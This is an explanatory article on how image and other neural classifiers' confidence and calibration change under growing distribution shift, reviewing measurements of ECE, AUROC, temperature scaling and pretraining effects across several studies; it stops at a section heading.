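# Classifier confidence under growing distribution shift, and the case for reporting uncertainty quality beside accuracy

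## Confidence, calibration and distribution shift

A neural classifier is a program, with parameters fitted to labelled examples, that assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "benign" or "malignant" for a skin image. Its confidence is the probability it gives to the class it predicts. People and other programs use this number to decide whether to act on the prediction. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) give two examples in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*. A self-driving car should rely more on its other sensors when its vision network has low confidence about whether there is an obstacle, and a diagnostic system should pass the patient to a doctor when its confidence is low.

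Confidence serves this purpose only to the extent that it tracks how often the classifier is right. Engineers can check this on held-out data that resemble the training data. But the data can change once the classifier is in use, such as when the weather turns, a hospital buys a new scanner or a breeder introduces a new variety of dog. Any such difference between the training data and the data in use is called a distribution shift. Accuracy usually drops as the shift grows, and ideally confidence drops with it.

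### From class scores to confidence

The last layer of a classifier produces one real number per class, the logits. The softmax function turns *K* logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into probabilities that sum to one:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose the logits for cat, dog and fox are 2, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.00, which add up to 11.11. Dividing each by the sum gives 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the classifier predicts "cat" with a confidence of 0.67. With *K* classes, the largest probability is always at least 1/*K*, which is 0.33 for three classes.

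Adding the same constant to every logit doesn't affect confidence, because the constant cancels in the fraction, but multiplying every logit by a number greater than 1 raises it. Logits of 4, 2 and 0 put the classes in the same order as before, but confidence is now 0.87, and at 10, 5 and 0 it is 0.99. A very high confidence can therefore come from the scale of the logits alone. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, attribute many confident errors to the fast growth of the exponential, which means a small addition to a logit can change the output substantially.

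### Calibration and the calibration gap

Accuracy is the share of predictions that are correct. Calibration is the agreement between confidence and that share. If a calibrated classifier makes 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8 each, about 80 of them are right. Guo and colleagues write the condition for perfect calibration as

$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1,}$$

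where $\hat{Y}$ is the predicted class, $Y$ the true one and $\hat{P}$ the confidence. The probability in this formula runs over a population of inputs and labels. No single prediction is calibrated or miscalibrated, and a classifier can meet the condition on one population and fail it badly on another.

The simplest summary is the calibration gap, mean confidence minus accuracy. Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, a study of networks for satellite and aerial images, report it with its sign: a positive gap means overconfidence, a negative one underconfidence. The gap has an obvious blind spot, in that too much confidence on some predictions can cancel too little on others. The expected calibration error (ECE) removes the cancellation. It sorts *n* predictions into *M* bins of similar confidence, takes the distance between accuracy and mean confidence in each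 bin $B_m$, and averages the distances, weighting each bin by its size:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Take 100 invented predictions and two bins.

| Confidence bin | Predictions | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5 | 40 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 60 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.15 |

The ECE is 0.4 × 0.10 + 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.13. Mean confidence over all 100 predictions is 0.70 and accuracy is 0.65, so the calibration gap is only +0.05. ECE is never smaller than the absolute gap, and the two are equal when every bin errs in the same direction. In *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy*, Su, Julbe i Juanola and Hu (2026) found that the two nearly coincided for their image classifiers. Like Lehmann and colleagues, they use 15 bins of equal width. ECE depends somewhat on the choice of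 bins, which is one reason researchers also report proper scoring rules, whose expected value is best when a forecaster reports its true probabilities.

### Ranking predictions

Calibration alone does not make confidence useful. A classifier that reported 0.7 for every input and was right 70 per cent of the time would have a gap and an ECE of zero, but its confidence would not help a doctor choose which cases to recheck. Its confidence lacks discrimination, the ability of a score to separate one group of cases from another.

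The usual measure of discrimination is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It equals the chance that a score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Suppose two correct predictions have confidences of 0.9 and 0.6, and two wrong ones have 0.7 and 0.5. The correct prediction has the higher confidence in three of the four pairs of one correct and one wrong prediction, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so adjusting them without changing their order can improve calibration but does not affect the AUROC.

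An AUROC is hard to interpret without knowing which cases count as positives. Error detection means telling wrong predictions from right ones, while shift detection means telling shifted inputs from familiar ones. Hendrycks and Gimpel treated these as separate problems and used the largest softmax probability as the score for both. A classifier may label an unfamiliar image correctly and an ordinary one incorrectly, so a score that is good at detecting shifted inputs can be poor at detecting errors.

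### Three kinds of unfamiliar input

Researchers commonly divide distribution shift into covariate shift and semantic shift. Under covariate shift, the inputs change but the relation between input and label stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night. The survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) describes semantic shift as the appearance of new classes, for which the model should make no prediction.

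A corrupted input shows a familiar kind of object that is hard to see, such as a dog in fog, and the correct label is still one of the classifier's classes. Lehmann and colleagues state explicitly that this holds only as long as the label can be recovered from what remains of the image. Under complete cloud cover, a satellite image may contain nothing that shows the land use.

An unseen subtype is a new variety of a known class. Su and colleagues train networks to name the order of an animal or plant, then test them on species absent from training but belonging to orders in the training data. Each image still has a correct answer and is usually sharp and well lit, but its content has changed. Li and Hoiem (2018) had earlier studied such cases in *Improving Confidence Estimates for Unfamiliar Examples*, using unseen dog breeds, animal species and human age groups. They consider it fair to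 test a classifier of cats and dogs on a new breed of dog, but not on a pizza.

The pizza belongs to no class the classifier knows, so every answer it can give is wrong, and neither accuracy nor the calibration gap is informative. For such inputs, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, look only at the spread of confidence and the entropy of the predicted probabilities, which measures how evenly they are distributed. Comparisons of confidence with accuracy apply only to corrupted inputs and unseen subtypes.

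### Grading severity

Measuring what happens as shift grows requires a scale, and the older way to get one is to create the shift in steps. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) applied 15 types of corruption, from noise and blur to weather effects and compression, to a standard set of test photographs, each at five levels of severity. Lehmann and colleagues use the same approach for aerial and satellite images. Their motion blur averages over 3, 5, 9, 15 and 21 neighbouring pixels at levels one to five, and their clouds cover from about a fifth of the image to all of it.

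Severity levels are ranks within one type of corruption, so level 3 of fog may do far more harm than level 3 of brightness. To correct for this in their overall score, Hendrycks and Dietterich added up a network's error rates over the five levels of each corruption and divided the sum by that of AlexNet, an older network used as the baseline.

The other method measures how far the test data lie from the training data. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, train a small auxiliary model to tell training inputs from test inputs. Their severity score for a whole dataset is the average probability this model gives that the test inputs belong to the test set. The score is 0.5 when the two sets are indistinguishable and 1 when the model separates them perfectly. Ievtushenko, Lämmel and Jürjens (2026), in *Diagnosing Generalization Boundaries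 in AI-Based Vulnerability Detection via Calibrated Embedding Distances*, score each input separately. Their inputs are pieces of program code, which a network represents as vectors. An input's severity is one minus its average cosine similarity to its nearest neighbours in the training set, and they sort the test inputs by this distance into ten bins of equal size. For unseen species, a biological family tree can supply a distance that doesn't depend on a network. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) uses two scales, one for change of content and one for change of style or lighting.

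Greater distance from the training data does not always mean more errors. In the code study, later vulnerabilities lay farthest from the training data, but accuracy fell most on unfamiliar software projects. The shape of a single curve is therefore hard to interpret, since stretching the severity axis makes any decline look gentler. Comparing two curves over the same inputs is safer. If accuracy falls by 30 points between two conditions and confidence falls by 10, those differences are the same whatever units the axis uses.

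### Why confidence should fall, and why training does not require it

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, call low confidence far from the training data a minimal requirement for any classifier. Li and Hoiem similarly write that "unfamiliarity should lead to lack of confidence." Calibration requires mean confidence to match accuracy, so if accuracy falls from 0.92 to 0.45 under some shift, a classifier that stays calibrated must lower its mean confidence by the same 47 points. If a shift leaves accuracy unchanged, as slightly brightening an image may, mean confidence need not change. Ovadia and colleagues include this qualification when they describe ideal behavior under shift.

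Ordinary training contains nothing that enforces this. Training searches for parameters θ that minimise the average cross-entropy loss over *N* labelled examples:

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)$$

Each term penalises a low probability for the correct label $y_i$ of one training input $x_i$. As Guo and colleagues note, the expected loss reaches its minimum only when the model reproduces the true conditional probabilities, but this expectation is taken over the distribution that supplied the training data. An input from outside that distribution appears in no term of the sum. Two networks that agree on all *N* training inputs therefore have identical losses, even if one gives an outside input a confidence of 0.99 and the other gives it 0.35. Fitting the training data still determines some output for every input, because all inputs share the same parameters,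 but the loss does not reward sensible confidence where there are no data. Tuning on a held-out validation set does not fix this if that set comes from the same source.

The training loss does not by itself determine whether a classifier's confidence is high or low far from the training data. Low confidence there is attainable, but it has to come from an added loss term, the architecture, or some side effect of fitting. Hein and colleagues add a term that penalises the highest class probability on artificial noise images. They also prove that radial basis function networks, whose logits are sums of bumps centred on the training points, give nearly equal probabilities to all classes far from the data.

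### Three claims about what happens

Discussions of overconfidence under shift often treat three different claims as one. The tables below illustrate these claims with invented figures for a classifier with ten equally common classes. Accuracy is the same in all three, and only confidence differs.

According to the boldest claim, confidence rises with severity.

| Severity (invented data) | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Calibration gap |
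|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.92 | 0.93 | +0.01 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.95 | +0.25 |
| 5 | 0.45 | 0.98 | +0.53 |

Hein and colleagues prove a statement of this kind for a common class of networks and for inputs scaled up without limit.

A more modest claim is that confidence falls, but more slowly than accuracy, so that the gap grows.

| Severity (invented data) | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Calibration gap |
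|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.92 | 0.93 | +0.01 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.85 | +0.15 |
| 5 | 0.45 | 0.76 | +0.31 |

Su and colleagues report this pattern for unseen subtypes, and the *Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark* (2026) reports it for multimodal models when some of their inputs are corrupted.

Kang and colleagues argue that as inputs move away from the training data, the predicted probabilities tend towards the single prediction that would minimise the training loss if the network had to ignore its input. For cross-entropy, that prediction matches the class frequencies in the training data, here 0.10 for each class.

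| Severity (invented data) | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Calibration gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.92 | 0.93 | +0.01 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.66 | −0.04 |
| 5 | 0.45 | 0.35 | −0.10 |

The invented classifier in the last table becomes underconfident, but the claim does not require that. Confidence can move towards the class frequencies while falling more slowly than accuracy, and the figures in the middle table would then fit both descriptions. A drift towards class frequencies also does not always mean low confidence. If 90 per cent of the training images show healthy tissue, a network that falls back on the frequencies predicts "healthy" with a confidence of 0.90, even if it extracts no useful information from the image.

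A network's confidence cannot both rise and fall over the same range of the same shift, though it could do one under moderate corruption and the other at extreme distances. A growing calibration gap does not show which is happening, because it appears in both of the first two tables. An experiment has to report mean confidence and accuracy separately at each level of severity to show whether confidence is rising or falling. Testing for the drift towards class frequencies also requires the full set of predicted probabilities.

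## How confidence and accuracy move as shift grows

### The 2019 benchmark

Ovadia and colleagues conducted one of the first large studies of calibration under graded shift. They trained residual networks, a common type of image classifier, on two standard photo collections, CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of very small images, and ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. They tested each network on 80 distorted copies of its test images, one for each of 16 types of distortion at five intensities. On both collections, accuracy fell and ECE rose as the distortions grew stronger. The standard CIFAR-10 network had a median ECE of 0.127 over the distorted copies, and 0.288 or more on the worst quarter. The corresponding ImageNet figures were 0.102 and 0.164.

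Doubling the number of filters in CIFAR-10 networks did not improve accuracy or calibration under medium and strong distortion. Good calibration on ordinary test images usually did not carry over to distorted ones. Ovadia and colleagues also tested several methods for improving uncertainty estimates. The estimates from every method got worse as shift increased, but those from ensembles, which average the predictions of several networks, worsened least.

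The pattern extended to data other than images. Ovadia and colleagues trained a network to predict clicks on online advertisements, using a dataset of 37 million records with 26 categorical features each. To simulate shift, they replaced these features with random values, raising the probability of replacement step by step. The network became worse at ranking clicks above non-clicks, and its calibration declined. Its Brier score, a proper scoring rule based on the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the true outcome, also deteriorated, mostly because of the component that measures calibration.

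In a text experiment, a network learned to sort newsgroup posts into ten topics and then received posts on ten other topics. With most methods, entropy was lowest on the familiar topics, higher on the unfamiliar ones and highest on sentences from an unrelated collection. Uncertainty rose as it should in this test, although only ensembles had consistently higher entropy on the unfamiliar topics.

In a summary for Google Research, Jasper Snoek and Zachary Nado, who co-wrote the study, concluded that the models become "confidently wrong" under shift instead of less certain. The ECE curves do not establish this, because ECE also grows when confidence falls more slowly than accuracy. Su and colleagues cite the same study as evidence that networks become less accurate and less confident as an image degrades.

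### Satellite images under cloud, noise and blur

Lehmann and colleagues report enough numbers to work out mean confidence. They tested 16 encoders, networks that turn an image into a vector of features. Eight had learned from satellite or aerial images, seven from ordinary photographs, and one was an untrained baseline that computes random features. They left the encoders unchanged ("frozen") and trained only a linear layer on top, which converts the features into logits. They did this for four image collections with 10 to 45 classes, such as types of land use. They then corrupted the test images with simulated cloud and shadow, detector noise, or blur from satellite motion, each at five severities.

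For each encoder, they tabulate accuracy on clean images and ECE at every severity, and they plot the signed calibration gap. The absolute gap between mean confidence and accuracy never exceeds the ECE, so mean confidence is at most accuracy plus ECE. Under shift, it should be close to this maximum, because almost every encoder was overconfident and overconfidence then accounts for nearly all of the ECE. On clean images, the error is small but its direction is less clear, so mean confidence can only be given as a range.

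| Condition (average of 16 encoders) | Accuracy | ECE | Mean confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.84 | 0.04 | 0.80 to 0.88 |
| Cloud, severity 3 | 0.34 | 0.35 | about 0.69 |
| Cloud, severity 5 | 0.15 | 0.50 | about 0.65 |
| Noise, severity 3 | 0.15 | 0.59 | about 0.74 |
| Noise, severity 5 | 0.08 | 0.67 | about 0.75 |
| Motion blur, severity 3 | 0.66 | 0.13 | about 0.79 |
| Motion blur, severity 5 | 0.47 | 0.26 | about 0.73 |

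Average confidence fell under all three corruptions, but by far less than accuracy. Under the heaviest cloud, accuracy dropped by 69 points and confidence by between 15 and 23. The lost information explains the drop in accuracy, but it does not justify a confidence of 0.65 when 15 per cent of the answers are right. Under noise, confidence stopped falling between severities 3 and 5, while accuracy roughly halved.

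A few encoders became more confident under shift, which the averages do not show. The clearest case is the random-feature baseline. On clean images it had an accuracy of 0.739 and an ECE of 0.039, so its mean confidence was at most 0.78. At cloud severity 5 its ECE was 0.82. If that error was overconfidence, as it was for almost every encoder, its mean confidence was at least 0.82 there and, by the same reasoning, at least 0.94 under the strongest noise. This encoder was about as well calibrated as the others on clean images, so this problem could not have been predicted from its clean ECE. Its features are not learned, so confidence can rise under corruption without any flaw in a learned representation.

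Among the trained encoders, mean confidence rose only under noise. TerraMind, one of the satellite encoders, had a mean confidence of at most 0.90 on clean images. Under the strongest noise, its mean confidence was higher, because it equaled an ECE of 0.90 plus the remaining accuracy. Confidence probably also rose for two other satellite encoders, Clay and Prithvi. If their accuracy was near the average of 0.08, Clay went from at most 0.87 to about 0.93 and Prithvi from at most 0.89 to about 0.91. Under the heaviest cloud, all three seem to have had about the same confidence as on clean images.

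The seven photograph encoders, in contrast, became less confident under the strongest noise. Their average ECE in that condition was 0.55, so even if all the correct predictions had come from these seven, their mean confidence could not have exceeded 0.74. On clean images it was at least 0.80. The satellite encoders had a higher average ECE than the photograph encoders in all 15 combinations of corruption and severity, although the two groups were nearly equal on clean images (0.034 and 0.038). At cloud severity 3, the average was 0.40 for the satellite encoders and 0.24 for the photograph encoders.

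It is unclear why training on satellite images makes things worse. Lehmann and colleagues point out that training on photographs usually includes blurred and recoloured copies, which may prepare an encoder for corruption. The two groups of encoders also differ in architecture and size. The results apply to frozen encoders with a simple layer on top, and the team did not test whether retraining the whole network would change them.

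### Deferral and model choice under corruption

A system with unreliable confidence might still be safe if its errors had lower confidence than its correct answers, since it could then defer the doubtful cases to a person. Lehmann and colleagues tested this by setting aside the 10 per cent of predictions with the lowest confidence and measuring how much accuracy improved on the rest. The improvement shrank towards zero as severity rose. It became slightly negative for the random-feature baseline under cloud and for three satellite encoders under noise, meaning the predictions set aside were right more often than the ones kept.

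The gain shrinks partly because lower accuracy limits how large it can be. At an accuracy of 0.84, setting aside the least confident tenth of predictions can raise accuracy to at most 0.93, and only if all of them are wrong. At an accuracy of 0.15, doing the same can raise it to at most 0.17.

Their other measure of deferral, the excess area under the risk-coverage curve, is more informative. The curve plots the error rate among the predictions a system keeps against the share it keeps, starting with the most confident. The excess area measures how far the system's confidence ranking is from an ideal one, in which every correct prediction has higher confidence than every wrong one. It rose from 0.038 on clean images to 0.187 at cloud severity 3 and 0.201 at severity 5.

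These values also depend on accuracy, so comparing them with random ordering helps separate that effect from the quality of the confidence ranking. For a classifier with accuracy $a$, ordering the predictions at random gives an expected excess area of about $-a \ln a$, which is 0.15 at the clean accuracy, 0.37 at cloud severity 3 and 0.28 at severity 5. By this rough calculation, the excess area was a quarter of the random value on clean images, half at severity 3 and 70 per cent at severity 5. Under shift, confidence still carried some information about which predictions were right, but much less than on clean images.

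Choosing the encoder with the best calibration on clean data may not avoid the problem, because Lehmann and colleagues found almost no relation between calibration rankings on clean data and under cloud. They used Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely, around 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. The correlation between the rankings by clean ECE and by ECE at cloud severity 3 was 0.07. Clean accuracy was a slightly better guide to shifted ECE, at 0.27. Accuracy rankings were more consistent between clean and cloudy data (0.39), but not between clean and noisy data (0.05).

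With only 16 encoders, each of these correlations is imprecise. The loss of agreement with rising severity is better supported, because it appeared under all three corruptions. The ECE rankings at cloud severities 3 and 5 had a correlation of 0.72, so a developer can learn something about how encoders will rank under heavy cloud by testing them under moderate cloud, but almost nothing about either by testing them on clean images. The best choice also depends on the corruption. Swin-Tiny, a photograph encoder, had by far the lowest ECE (0.09) at cloud severity 3 but was only average under motion blur.

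The amount of training data affected the rankings similarly. When Lehmann and colleagues cut the training data from 75 per cent of the available images to 1 per cent, the accuracy ranking stayed largely the same, with a correlation of 0.75, but the ECE ranking did not, with a correlation of 0.28. Calibration was also worst with the least data.

### Features that change little under corruption

Lehmann and colleagues looked for a possible reason inside the encoders. They used centered kernel alignment (CKA) to compare the features of clean and corrupted images. CKA measures how closely a set of images keeps the same arrangement in feature space, and equals 1 if the arrangement is identical apart from rotation and overall scale. Under corruption, the satellite encoders averaged about 0.82 and the photograph encoders about 0.61.

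Lehmann and colleagues also measured how far each image's features moved and correlated this distance with confidence. If confidence responded to corruption as it should, the correlation would be strongly negative. It was weak for both groups, at about −0.17 for the photograph encoders and −0.07 for the satellite encoders. They then counted the wrong predictions made with confidence above 0.9 on images whose features had moved more than the median distance. These made up 14 per cent of the satellite encoders' predictions and 6 per cent of the photograph encoders'.

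Across the encoders, CKA correlated positively with the increase in ECE in all 15 combinations of corruption and severity. The median rank correlation was 0.39, and six of the 15 were significant at the 5 per cent level. The proposed explanation is that training on satellite images produces features that barely respond to corruption, so the linear layer receives no signal that would lower its confidence.

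This cannot be the whole explanation, because if the features did not move at all, the predictions would not change and accuracy would not fall. However, CKA is unaffected by rotation and can stay high when every individual image has moved. An encoder may therefore preserve the arrangement of its images while they cross class boundaries. Panopticon, another satellite encoder, had a CKA of 0.79 but the smallest share of confident errors of this kind, which is a counterexample to any simple rule. The evidence is a correlation among 15 encoders that differ in many other ways, and Lehmann and colleagues present it as such.

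### Unseen subtypes of known classes

Su and colleagues tested networks on unseen subtypes of the classes they were trained on. The images are undamaged, unlike those with clouds or noise, and the network has to name only the broad class. Their largest set, ImageNet-25, has 25 broad categories such as "dog" and "fungus", with 383 seen and 3,872 unseen subtypes. Living-17 and Nonliving-26 have two seen and two unseen subtypes per class. iNaturalist-25 has 25 biological orders, with 3,427 seen and 3,427 unseen species. They also used CIFAR-100 as a small-scale check. They trained up to five network designs on each set, all from random starting values.

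The table gives their results for ResNet-50, a widely used residual network, in per cent.

| Image set | Accuracy, seen → unseen | Mean confidence, seen → unseen | ECE, seen → unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-25 | 91.0 → 60.7 | 93.4 → 82.3 | 2.5 → 21.7 |
| Living-17 | 89.2 → 56.8 | 93.4 → 84.4 | 4.5 → 27.6 |
| Nonliving-26 | 84.0 → 45.3 | 88.1 → 71.8 | 4.4 → 26.5 |
| iNaturalist-25 | 76.2 → 63.6 | 86.6 → 82.9 | 10.3 → 19.3 |

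Across all network designs, accuracy fell by 29 to 40 points and confidence by 7 to 16 on every set except iNaturalist-25, where accuracy fell by 7 to 13 points and confidence by as little as 2. Comparing the smallest drop in confidence with the largest drop in accuracy would exaggerate the mismatch, because they came from different sets. In every case, confidence fell by less than half as much as accuracy.

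Newer designs did not stay better calibrated as shift grew. The vision transformer ViT-B/16 had either the largest increase in ECE among the five designs or one within half a point of the largest on each of ImageNet-25, Living-17 and Nonliving-26.

Confidence also separated correct predictions from wrong ones less well. On ImageNet-25, the AUROC for error detection fell from 0.931 on seen subtypes to 0.783 on unseen ones, while on iNaturalist-25 it fell only from 0.895 to 0.846. Both unseen-subtype values are still well above chance, so deferring the least confident cases would catch some of the errors. But on ImageNet-25 the area under the risk-coverage curve, which averages the error rate over every share of predictions a system might keep, rose about 18-fold, from 0.011 to 0.196. The overall error rate rose about fourfold, from 9 to 39 per cent, so errors grew proportionally more among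 the most confident predictions than overall.

The averages cover classes with very different results. On ImageNet-25, accuracy was 96.0 per cent on seen kinds of big cat but 5.3 per cent on unseen kinds, where ECE was 81 points. On unseen dog breeds, accuracy was 96.0 per cent and ECE was 2.2 points. The training data contained 117 kinds of dog and only three kinds of big cat. Across the 25 classes, those with more seen subtypes tended to show less overconfidence on unseen ones, with a rank correlation of −0.82.

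To test whether the number of subtypes was the cause, Su and colleagues trained networks with one to four subtypes per class and kept the number of images per class constant. With more subtypes, the difference in ECE between seen and unseen subtypes shrank from 31 to 23 points. Accuracy on unseen subtypes rose from 26.1 to 45.8 per cent, and adding the ECE to accuracy suggests that mean confidence also rose, from about 59 to 72 per cent. More varied training data therefore reduced overconfidence by raising accuracy more than it raised confidence.

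### Corruption and new subtypes at equal accuracy loss

Confidence might respond weakly to a loss of accuracy, whatever its cause. To test this, Su and colleagues applied 15 types of corruption at five severities to images of the seen subtypes. For a fair comparison, they interpolated between severities to find the point at which each type reduced accuracy as much as the unseen subtypes did. They left out types that could not match this loss within the five levels. The table shows the loss of confidence in percentage points, again for ResNet-50.

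| Image set | Corruption types compared | Loss under corruption | Loss on unseen subtypes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-25 | 14 | 18.6 | 10.8 |
| Living-17 | 11 | 19.0 | 8.9 |
| Nonliving-26 | 11 | 23.1 | 16.2 |
| iNaturalist-25 | 3 | 8.3 | 3.8 |

For the same average accuracy loss of about 28 points, corruption lowered confidence by an average of 17.3 points and new subtypes lowered it by 9.9. The calibration gap therefore widened by roughly 11 points under corruption and roughly 19 under new subtypes. Both shifts produced overconfidence, but the undamaged images of new subtypes produced considerably more. The iNaturalist-25 figure is the least certain because only three corruption types were mild enough to match its small accuracy loss.

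A monitoring system that raises an alarm when confidence falls would therefore be more likely to detect a dirty lens than an unfamiliar species, even if both caused the same number of errors.

### Recalibration and detection on unseen subtypes

The most common fix for poor calibration is temperature scaling, which divides all logits by one constant, the temperature, chosen on held-out data. Su and colleagues chose it on images of seen subtypes, since a developer would have no others. For ResNet-50, this reduced ECE on unseen subtypes by between 18 per cent (from 21.7 to 17.8 points on ImageNet-25) and 57 per cent (from 19.3 to 8.3 points on iNaturalist-25). Both values were still far above the 1.4 points that the same networks had on seen subtypes after scaling. Vector scaling, which adjusts each class separately, worked slightly better on ImageNet-25 but worse on the other three sets.

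The correction failed partly because it was too small. Temperatures chosen on seen subtypes were between 1.2 and 1.7. When Su and colleagues instead chose temperatures using labels from the unseen subtypes, which a developer would not have, the values were about 2 to 3, and ECE on those subtypes dropped to between 2 and 5 points. But this stronger correction made the networks underconfident on familiar subtypes, where ECE rose to about 10 points. A system would therefore need to recognise unfamiliar images and apply the stronger correction only to them. Even then, the order of the confidence scores within the unseen group would barely improve.

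Su and colleagues therefore tested three scores for telling unseen subtypes from seen ones, which is a form of shift detection. The first was the largest softmax probability. The second, the energy score, combines all the logits into one number. The third, the Mahalanobis distance, measures how far an image's features lie from the nearest class centre in the training data, adjusted for the features' spread. The largest softmax probability had an AUROC of 0.72 to 0.74 on the three ImageNet-based sets and 0.56 on iNaturalist-25. The energy score did about the same. At a threshold that falsely flagged 5 per cent of images of seen subtypes, the softmax score detected 12 to 16 per cent of images of unseen subtypes on the ImageNet-based sets and 6 per cent on iNaturalist-25.

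The Mahalanobis distance was slightly worse than guessing, with an AUROC of 0.45 to 0.47. Su and colleagues attribute this to the training task. Training a network only to label images "dog" doesn't push the features of different breeds apart, so the features of an unfamiliar breed end up among those of familiar ones.

### Large pretrained image models

Su and colleagues trained their main networks from scratch, but many developers now start from a model already trained on a very large image collection. Several recent measurements suggest that this difference matters.

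*Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) provides the strongest evidence that calibration does not always worsen with shift. It compared three older image classifiers with three newer, extensively pretrained ones, ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, the newer models were underconfident. ConvNeXt had an accuracy of 0.862 and an ECE of 0.094, so its mean confidence was about 0.77. The study then applied 19 types of corruption at five severities. As severity increased, the ECE of the older models rose steadily, but that of the newer models fell.

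The same split appeared on ImageNet-V2, a new set of photographs collected by the original sampling procedure. ECE rose by 0.016 to 0.051 for the older models and fell by 0.022 to 0.037 for the newer ones. On ImageNet-A, a collection of unusually difficult photographs, the older models became much worse calibrated and the newer ones changed little. That comparison is somewhat unfair to the older group, which includes a ResNet-50, because ImageNet-A contains photographs selected because a ResNet-50 misclassifies them.

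These results contradict the expectation that ECE must grow with shift, but they do not show that confidence tracked accuracy. Hekler and colleagues report that confidence rose relative to accuracy in all the models. The newer models started out underconfident, so this rise brought them closer to perfect calibration. For example, the signed calibration gap might go from +0.03 to +0.15 in an older model and from −0.09 to −0.02 in a newer one (invented figures). ECE would rise for the older model and fall for the newer one, although the gap moves upwards in both. Hekler and colleagues also found that the rise was smaller in the newer models, which is a real advantage.

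The initial underconfidence acts as a margin of safety, and ordinary recalibration removes it. Hekler and colleagues found that temperature scaling reduced ConvNeXt's ECE on clean images from 0.094 to 0.016, but raised EVA's ECE under the strongest corruption by 0.034.

The advantage also disappeared on a different task. Hekler and colleagues retrained several of the models on about 10,000 images of skin lesions and corrupted the test images. Calibration error again rose with classification error for every design, including ConvNeXt and BEiT. They conclude that the robustness on ImageNet came from training, particularly pretraining on large amounts of similar data, rather than network design, but they did not vary these factors separately.

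Similarity to the pretraining data is not enough to prevent overconfidence, however. In tests by Lehmann and colleagues, encoders pretrained on satellite images became more overconfident on corrupted satellite images than encoders pretrained on photographs did.

A broader study supports the view that pretraining helps, at least compared with training from scratch. In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) trained 420 models on eight tasks with natural shifts. The test images came, for example, from different mammography scanners, hospital X-ray departments or wildlife camera locations than the training images. Models that started from large pretrained networks were better calibrated on the shifted images than models trained from scratch, even after the models trained from scratch were recalibrated with a method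 designed for shifted data. Based on a further comparison, the researchers attributed the benefit to pretraining rather than to the larger size of the networks. Suitable recalibration still reduced the pretrained models' calibration error under shift considerably.

Su and colleagues ran one check on unseen subtypes with a pretrained network, using ImageNet-25. Accuracy fell by 28.0 points, almost as much as without pretraining, but confidence fell by 14.5 points instead of 11.2. ECE rose by 12.8 points instead of 19.2. The Mahalanobis distance also became useful for detecting unseen subtypes, with an AUROC of 0.75.

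Pretraining also nearly erased the difference between corruption and new subtypes in how closely the loss of confidence matched the loss of accuracy. Su and colleagues divided the first loss by the second, which gives a ratio of 1 if the two are equal. The ratio was higher in the pretrained network than in the one trained from scratch for new subtypes (0.52 versus 0.37) and lower for corruption (0.56 versus 0.76). The finding that confidence is more misleading under new subtypes may therefore hold mainly for networks trained from scratch, although one pretrained network on one image set is weak evidence either way.

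### Which claims the measurements support

The table compares these measurements with the three claims: confidence rises with severity, confidence falls more slowly than accuracy, and the predicted probabilities drift towards the class frequencies in the training data.

| Measurement | What happened to mean confidence | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Ovadia and colleagues, distorted photographs | Not separable from accuracy in the ECE figures | Rising or slowly falling confidence |
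| Lehmann and colleagues, average of 16 encoders | Fell by much less than accuracy | Slowly falling confidence |
| Lehmann and colleagues, random features under cloud and noise; TerraMind under noise | Rose | Rising confidence |
| Su and colleagues, unseen subtypes | Fell by less than half as much as accuracy | Slowly falling confidence |
| Hekler and colleagues, newer models on ImageNet | Fell, since ECE stayed small while accuracy dropped | Slowly falling confidence, from an underconfident start |
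| Roschewitz and colleagues, natural shifts | Not separable from accuracy in the ECE and Brier scores | None specifically |

Confidence usually falls slowly under the shifts that these researchers tested. Under corruption, it rises in a minority of encoders, mostly at severities where accuracy is close to chance. Su and colleagues compare only two groups, seen and unseen, so they do not measure what happens as subtypes become more distant from the training data.

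None of the studies directly tests the drift towards class frequencies. A fall in average confidence is compatible with it, but in the satellite experiment the probabilities did not come close to class frequencies. With 10 to 45 classes of roughly equal size, predicting class frequencies would give a confidence of 0.10 or less, whereas average confidence under the heaviest cloud was still about 0.65. Under noise, the probabilities moved no closer to class frequencies between severities 3 and 5, and those of the random-feature baseline moved away from them.

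## Why confidence rises when inputs are scaled far beyond the training range

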